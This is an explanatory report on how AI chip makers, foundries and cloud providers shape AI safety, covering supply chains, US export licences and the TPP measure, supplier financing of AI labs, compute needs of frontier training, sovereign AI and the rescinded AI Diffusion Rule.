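# How AI Chip and Cloud Suppliers Shape AI Safety Worldwide

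## The basics of AI chips, cloud computing and export licences

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) are another. These chips do a huge number of simple calculations at once, which is most of what a large model needs. Frontier capacity means having enough of these chips, in one place or network, to train or run models near the best in the world.

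The suppliers of this hardware are the few companies that design, make, assemble or rent out AI chips, or build the machines that produce them. They matter to people who work on AI safety because hardware is the part of AI that is easiest to count and to withhold. Anyone who has a model's files can copy them quickly, but copying an advanced chip takes a factory that very few companies know how to run. A government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival will therefore look at chips early on, as will a government that wants frontier AI of its own. Both have to deal with the suppliers, which want to sell their products, and with the United States, which licenses the export of many of those products.

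### From lithography machine to data centre

Other companies make Nvidia's chips in their own factories, using machines they buy from ASML, a Dutch company. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It sells and services these machines, subject to Dutch export controls, but never owns the chips made with them.

Its most important customer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as the company's foundries. Nvidia owns the design and chooses who may buy the finished product, so TSMC can't simply sell the chips to someone else. But TSMC controls how much factory time each designer gets, which matters a lot in a shortage.

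AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Nvidia buys memory from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging process called CoWoS joins the processor and memory on one base. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products. A hold-up at any step delays the steps after it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that factory capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep pace with demand.

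Nvidia's direct customers include distributors, board makers and server manufacturers, which sell the chips on to end users. A chip may belong to a Taiwanese server maker, and perhaps a distributor, before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026. Having several owners in quick succession also creates openings for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

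The last owner is usually a cloud company, which rents out computing over a network. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. Both kinds house and power the chips and decide who may log in. The customer never owns the hardware and may use it from another country, an arrangement known as remote access. This is awkward for export law because someone abroad can use the chip without it crossing a border. Nvidia no longer owns the chip by this stage, but it still writes much of the software the chip needs.

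Google's TPUs pass through fewer companies. Google designs them with the chip company Broadcom, buys them from the factory and keeps them in its own data centres, so the same company designs the chips, owns them and rents them out. This is starting to change. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, noted that Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in GPUs, designs chips, pays a foundry to make them and sells them, much as Nvidia does.

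### Market shares

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a mixed group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, whose spending had nearly tripled in a year. Nvidia had also raised its commitments to buy from its own suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion.

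Nvidia held about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which predicts that this share will shrink as large customers design their own chips. Those customers would still depend on TSMC, which makes the in-house chips of all five big hyperscalers as well as Nvidia's chips.

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. The research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market among companies that only make chips for others in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). The consultancy IDC defines the market much more broadly, and its analyst Zeng (2026) expected TSMC to reach 44% in 2026. Both figures include factories that make older and cheaper products, so neither is quite right for AI chips. *The Architecture of AI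 Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an older but more relevant figure, putting TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023.

Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the published shares add up to 101%). Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of this memory in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein worked this out from Korean export statistics, so it is only a good guess.

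Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most of any company, mainly because of its own TPUs, so Google built up that capacity largely without buying from the biggest chip seller.

### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, administers the Export Administration Regulations. Before shipping a chip, an exporter must work out whether these rules require a licence. That depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

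An exporter first has to classify the item. Every controlled item has a code, and the relevant ones here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Suppose an exporter wants to send several thousand 3A090 chips to a data-centre company in Germany.

These chips need a licence for export to China and the other countries in BIS's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but not to Germany. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia mentions Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as affected markets. Five more countries joined the list in November 2026.

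Now suppose that the German company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing. The exporter then needs a licence even though the chips will never leave Germany. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement covers any company if it or its parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that this test dates from 17 November 2023 and that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applies. Doubt had arisen when BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that it never enforced. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that face their own restrictions.

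Finally, suppose that the German company has a German parent but means to rent the chips to a Chinese AI developer. Lawyers can argue about how the older rules treated such a rental. Since 19 November 2026 an end-use control requires a licence if the rental is large enough, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Readers of the official text will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "Artificial Intelligence". An executive order changed the term, and the chips are the same.)

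This end-use control applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the use is occurring or will occur, which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. An exporter that asks sensible questions and is given convincing lies is therefore in a much better position than one that deliberately avoids asking. A shipment straight to a controlled country, however, needs a licence whatever the exporter knows about the user.

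BIS can refuse an application, grant it, or grant it with conditions. For example, a policy set out in the Federal Register has applied to certain chips for China since January 2026. It caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers, and it requires the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but US export rules can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule. Broadly, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Leading foundries rely on American tools, and chip designers on American design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip made outside China. The version for advanced computing applies to destinations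 worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foundry can therefore need a US licence for a sale in which neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes an early case, from October 2023, in which BIS required foundries to obtain licences before sending chips to two Chinese developers and their subsidiaries.

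An older rule also gives the United States jurisdiction over some foreign products, depending on how much controlled American content they contain. Small amounts normally don't count. The November 2026 end-use control removes that allowance for the chips it covers, so putting them into a foreign-made server doesn't take them out of US jurisdiction.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips belong in class 3A090, the rules need a measure of speed. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

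TPP = (peak operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of each operation)

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The speed must be the "dense" figure, which is measured without skipping zeros, a shortcut that lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed.

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 990 × 16 = 15,840. Using 8-bit numbers instead barely changes the score, because the chip runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the same is true of most AI chips. The H100's score is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800 set by the October 2023 rules. Its predecessor, the A100, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above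 the threshold.

TPP can also be added up across chips. The November 2026 remote access rule begins to apply at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. But TPP is a theoretical measure that leaves out how fast data moves in and out of the processor, so the rules also use memory bandwidth, the speed of connections between chips, and performance density, which is TPP relative to the size of the chip.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to December 2026

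Nvidia describes its recent experience as "a series of shifting and expanding export control restrictions", though several changes since 2025 have loosened the rules.

- October 2022: BIS places controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- July 2023: Washington tells Nvidia that some A100 and H100 sales elsewhere, including parts of the Middle East, need licences.
- October 2023: BIS covers more chips and countries, and adds the headquarters test.
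- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes further rules on foreign-made items, advanced computing and chipmaking tools.
- 15 January 2025: Commerce publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, records.
- January 2025: BIS adds due diligence duties for foundries.
- April 2025: Washington requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
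- August 2025: Washington licenses some H20 sales to China.
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends its rule on affiliates of listed companies until 9 November 2026.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 15 January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and similar chips.
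- February 2026: Washington licenses small H200 shipments to China.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms the headquarters test.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 3 December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answers questions about chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee, as ABC News reported.

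## What it means for a supplier to shape AI safety

Export law leaves many decisions to suppliers. A licence allows Nvidia to sell to a Chinese customer but doesn't require it to, and no rule determines which of two American cloud companies gets Nvidia's chips first. Supplier discretion means the choices that law, physics and competition leave to a supplier. Supplier influence is narrower. A supplier has influence over an outcome if a different lawful choice by the supplier would have changed it.

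A supplier shapes AI safety only if it had another option that was legal, technically possible and commercially survivable, and if taking that option would have changed the result after everyone else had reacted. Many claims about supplier power are weak on the second condition. If Nvidia turns a customer away and AMD sells it equally good chips a month later, Nvidia has caused little more than a month's delay. A month may matter, so influence is a matter of degree. Influence can also be good for safety, since a supplier that turns down a suspicious order affects the outcome as much as one that fills it.

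### Allocation, design, information and lobbying

When chips are scarce, the supplier decides which customers get them first. Larry Ellison, the chairman of the cloud company Oracle, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for GPUs over dinner. Both men could afford the chips, so price wasn't deciding who got them. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia nonetheless opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made a version of that principle law.

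A supplier also chooses what to build. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600), which put it under the legal limit. It then made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. No regulator had asked for these chips, and Nvidia could legally sell them until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

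Suppliers often know more than governments about where chips are because they have the orders and support requests. Nvidia also has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. The case that has caused the most trouble involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that press reports have linked to possible diversion of chips to China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Some accused him of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026). Some licence duties depend on what the exporter knows, so how thoroughly a supplier chooses to investigate affects what the law requires of it.

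Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, more than half of its $3.46 million in-house total for the year, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1. Its five in-house lobbyists, two of whom had previously lobbied for Intel, worked on bills including the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported chips. These sums are tiny for Nvidia, whose revenue was $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or about $3.46 million every eight minutes. Spending is probably a poor guide to its influence, because a conversation between Huang and a president costs almost nothing and isn't included in lobbying totals.

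### How suppliers finance their customers

Suppliers also pay for some of the demand for their own products. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). That was nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier and almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI labs (companies that develop frontier models).

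Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds came to another $32 billion. In a similar earlier deal, a September 2025 order worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. CoreWeave could then buy chips with less fear that their capacity would go unsold.

Nvidia had also guaranteed $118 billion of credit, including $105 billion for PORTS-Pike, a data-centre project in Ohio that will house Nvidia hardware. A guarantor pays only if the borrower can't, so a guarantee needs little cash at the start, but it can persuade lenders to fund a project they would otherwise refuse.

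The hyperscalers have financed labs for longer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft was left with about 27% of the company, then worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024 and supplies it with computing, including Amazon's own chips. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, which runs on Nvidia chips. These ownership shares change with each funding round.

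Critics call this circular funding. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab spends the money renting computers from a cloud company, the cloud company orders more chips to serve the lab, and the chip company books the order as revenue. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. Kisner also called Nvidia "double exposed", because a slump in AI would cut both its chip sales and the value of its shareholdings.

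The charge that Nvidia funds its own sales is partly right. Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of shares in other companies over nine months, equal to about 54% of its data-centre revenue from a single quarter. Even if all that money had come back as chip orders, other money would have paid for most of Nvidia's sales over those nine months. Its credit guarantees are harder to dismiss because they can support far more borrowing than Nvidia could comfortably lend directly.

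Who gets the money matters more for AI safety, though. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive until the company reinstated Huang in late November (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week*, 2026), told analysts that Nvidia would help finance only select customers' data centres, after looking closely at each company and its plans. Nvidia is therefore choosing, to some extent, which companies get to build frontier capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere, but it's much less clear that a project needing $105 billion of credit support could have. Double exposure also gives Nvidia an extra reason to oppose any slowdown in frontier development, whatever the reason for the slowdown.

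### State power and the structural power of business

People often confuse supplier influence with American power over chips. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described that kind of state power in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence". They argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it by cutting off a rival (the "chokepoint effect") or watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The foreign direct product rule gives the US government similar power over chips made in Taiwan.

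In this theory the company at the hub is mostly a tool of the state. That fits a refused licence, where the supplier's wishes make no difference, better than it fits the panopticon effect. BIS has no sensors in foreign data centres, so much of what it can see depends on what suppliers collect and pass on. Huang told the Senate committee that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government. If Nvidia complied with the law but shared less than it could, its own influence would reduce the state's power.

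Businesses can also have structural power, which doesn't require them to lobby or even complain. Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that governments shy away from policies that discourage investment, because voters punish them when jobs and growth disappear. A senator might vote against a chip bill purely from fear of what it would do to the stock market, given that Nvidia alone was worth $3.7 trillion in mid-November 2026. Nothing Nvidia decided that week would have changed the senator's vote, so under the counterfactual test, Nvidia had no influence over it. The test will therefore tend to understate the political power of very large suppliers.

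### Three hard cases

Huang holds that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply fully. A supplier that complies fully can still have a lot of influence. It has none if BIS refuses a licence, but if BIS grants one, the supplier still has to decide whether to sell, to whom and how much, so the licence alone doesn't explain why it made the sale. The supplier may also have lobbied for the policy or designed the product to fit it. However, a rival with the same licence and a similar chip could reduce the supplier's influence to almost nothing.

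Google is hard to classify because it can shape frontier AI without selling chips. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, uses slightly under half of Google's computing capacity, leaving the rest for Google's other products and cloud customers. Google could legally give DeepMind less and rivals such as Anthropic more. Because Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, that change could be large enough to matter, so Google passes the test. When Google decides how DeepMind trains its models, it acts as a developer, and calling that supplier influence would be a stretch.

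TSMC has less influence over AI safety than its near-monopoly on making AI chips suggests. If it stopped making them, frontier development would slow drastically everywhere, but TSMC couldn't do that and survive as a business, so the option fails the first step of the test. Most of its influence comes from routine decisions about which designers get scarce factory and packaging capacity, and how carefully to check that customers are who they claim to be. In October 2024, it suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Closer checks beforehand might have kept those chips from Huawei.

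### The argument for supplier influence

The case for thinking that suppliers' commercial interests shape AI safety needs five premises:

1. Developing frontier AI takes a lot of computing power ("compute").
2. Only a few firms can supply it.
3. Those firms have real discretion over who gets it and on what terms.
4. Their commercial interests sometimes diverge from what safety requires.
5. Their choices change outcomes that matter for safety.

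One way chip supply can affect safety is by changing the number of frontier developers. Having more of them makes it harder to agree on a slowdown and easier for a careless developer to get ahead, but having fewer leaves a handful of companies with a worrying amount of power. People who agree about what suppliers are doing may therefore still disagree about whether it's bad.

Suppliers also shape AI safety when they and their customers choose where the chips go, because that choice affects which government has power over the data centre. A regulator can inspect a data centre on its own soil, or order it to shut down, far more easily than one abroad.

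Chips also matter for verifying agreements to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the GPU-hours used by every job it runs and publish each activity's share of the total. In their illustration, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An auditor would also need to know how many chips the company has, and suppliers' sales records are an obvious place to check.

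### How much compute frontier AI needs

The first premise seemed the safest of the five until 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on the company's models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations.

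A quick calculation shows how few chips this is. Assume that training achieves 40% of the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second and lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

H100s needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, enough for nearly 500 such runs at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably held fewer than 4 million of these. To prevent a particular company from ever doing one run of this size, a supplier would have to monitor a very large number of sellers and providers that rent out chips.

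According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it does not slow its own research. Algorithmic progress would make this possible by getting more capability from the same compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure that progress. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability, and related it to training compute:

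C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta used the same recipe for all the models in a generation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

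Overall frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, so algorithms accounted for a little over half of the gain. A forum post called *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of about 60% to 80%. The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Its plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which Llama generation k is taken from.

If the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year, the run that needs 32,000 H100s today would need about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two years. That isn't far above the roughly 760 at which BIS's new remote access rule starts to apply. At that rate, a chip restriction would delay such a run, but it would have to keep tightening to maintain the same delay.

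The fall may well be slower for small players, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Someone with little compute would then get little from the frontier labs' discoveries, even with full access to them. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress is the same at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to check.

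Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, and most presumably fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling research compute with the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but the true effect is very unlikely to be zero.

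*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ run above would cost about $140 million, so most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments, synthetic data and serving customers. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic has called it "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". Anthropic supports export controls, which gives it some reason to stress the importance of compute, but its spending makes the claim believable.

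The new figures also cover only "most" Claude models. Vladimir Nesov noted this in reply to a worried forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), adding that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations and guessing that they did.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Staying at the frontier takes enormous compute, but reaching a level that the leaders passed a year or two ago takes much less, and less each year. Suppliers therefore have more influence over who leads than over who eventually gets a given dangerous capability. This is a particular problem for verification. backslashN worried that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would miss smaller ones that had become dangerous. Laws that use compute as a trigger have a similar problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations,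 and Anthropic has argued for 10²⁵ since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Evidence for the other premises

Market shares mostly support the premise that few firms supply frontier compute, but they provide little evidence of how fast customers could switch suppliers. Hyperscalers' own chips reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on TSMC. We would learn more from how quickly Chinese factories can replace both companies than from another year of sales figures.

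Good evidence of real discretion would be a case in which two suppliers faced the same rules and acted differently, or one in which a supplier declined a sale it could legally have made. Shortages are a good place to look for such cases, because every chip has several willing buyers. A supplier then loses almost nothing by turning one down, and it can't plausibly claim that competition forced it to sell.

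A supplier's interests don always conflict with safety. A smuggling scandal, for example, is bad for Nvidia as well as for export policy. Conflicts are easiest to see when a safety measure would reduce sales. A supplier's published safety commitments are weak evidence of good intentions unless it keeps them even when that means losing an order.

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, as the H800 shows. If Nvidia had never designed the H800, DeepSeek would have lacked the chips on which it trained V3. But DeepSeek's parent company had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek might have trained a similar model on those, more slowly. To judge how much Nvidia's decision mattered, one would need to know how much longer that would have taken, and what other chips DeepSeek could have bought or rented in the meantime.

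## Which governments obtain frontier computing capacity

Many governments now want their own frontier computing capacity, and suppliers sell it to them as "sovereign AI". The term refers to computing capacity and models that a government considers its own. There is no agreed standard for what qualifies, so a country can announce sovereign AI without owning any chips.

### Four meanings of sovereign AI

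Sovereign AI can mean that a government owns the chips, either directly or through a state company. It can also mean that the chips are located in the country, though they may belong to a foreign cloud company. In a stricter sense, it means that the government decides who may log in and no foreign power can cut off the service or demand the data. Some governments mainly want to own the models, which they could train on chips rented from abroad.

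A country can host far more advanced chips than it owns. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal under which Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may have up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

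Governments struggle to control access to data held by a foreign supplier. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry that the company couldn't guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent, but added that this had never happened. Although the servers were in Europe, Microsoft still had to obey American law.

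Whether a state owns chips or only hosts them also matters for safety, because a state that owns 100,000 chips can train whatever it likes on them. If it only hosts them, it could seize them in a crisis, but it would then lose the owner's engineers and software.

Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips, mostly encourages countries to own them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence", arguing that a country's data reflects its culture and history. Hyperscalers tend to sell "sovereign cloud" services instead, promising local storage and local staff while keeping ownership of the hardware.

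Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion of sovereign AI revenue in fiscal 2026, over twice the previous year's figure. That was about 9% of its total revenue for the year, which came to $216 billion. More recent figures are harder to find. The breakdown of Nvidia's November 2026 results by secwatch.observer has no separate line for governments, and a state-backed cloud company could reasonably count as an AI cloud, an enterprise or a sovereign customer.

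### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to settle which countries could have frontier capacity. The rule would have imposed a worldwide, three-tier licensing system, according to Kharon, a research firm that covers sanctions and trade controls. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could have imported almost unlimited numbers of chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could have imported almost none. The middle tier contained all other countries, including the Gulf states, India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 members of the European Union.

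Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, this is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 50,000 chips

A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year didn't count towards the cap. A company that passed a security review could also apply for its own allowance, which rose to the equivalent of roughly 320,000 H100s over two years. American hyperscalers could get a general approval to build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing capacity in the United States and no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

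The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models abroad if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Models whose weights were already public were exempt. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would also have been exempt.

The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to places willing to accept security conditions, according to a summary published at the time by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "misguided" and praised the first Trump administration's approach. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, predicted that it would be among the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. Microsoft first said that it could comply. In February 2025, its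 president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps but keep the security standards, arguing that middle-tier countries would otherwise turn to China. That change would have favoured Microsoft, which could meet the standards more easily than a small cloud company could. Anthropic, a large buyer of computing, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement and sent one to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had still not repealed the old rule, which left companies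 to make risk-based decisions about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including its export category for model weights, Morrison Foerster reported.

### How far suppliers caused the rule's end

Suppliers wanted the rule rescinded, but that doesn't show that they caused BIS to rescind it. Foreign governments had also objected, and the White House had changed hands. President Trump was about to make chip deals with countries in the middle tier, and he landed in Saudi Arabia the day BIS announced the decision.

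Suppliers' influence is better judged by what the same administration did when it disagreed with one of them. In April 2025, a month before dropping the Diffusion Rule, it required licences for Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on chips and orders it could no longer use. In November 2026 it extended chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Neither would have happened if Nvidia could simply have had the rules it wanted. The Diffusion Rule would probably have disappeared, or at least lost its caps, without help from suppliers. Their lobbying may have made this happen sooner, and it gave officials ready-made arguments.

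The Gulf states had needed licences to buy chips since 2023, and they still did after the Diffusion Rule ended. In November 2025, the US government authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two Gulf companies. A GB300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 40,000, so each company's full allocation was equivalent to at least 88,000 H100s. That is well over the Diffusion Rule's cap for a country, but well under its separate allowance for a company that had passed the security review.

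The main change was in how Washington decides on chip exports. The Diffusion Rule used a formula, which left little to negotiate. Under the system that followed, each large sale to the Gulf depended on a deal between governments, which gave more influence to people who could get a meeting with the president, including both Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Gulf royalty.

### The Gulf agreements

The first big agreement was largely Microsoft's work. In April 2024, the company invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's links to China. As part of the deal, which the Biden administration encouraged, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies also signed security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped to shape. Microsoft then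 obtained licences to bring chips into the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for its own data centres. By November 2025, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there and had permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

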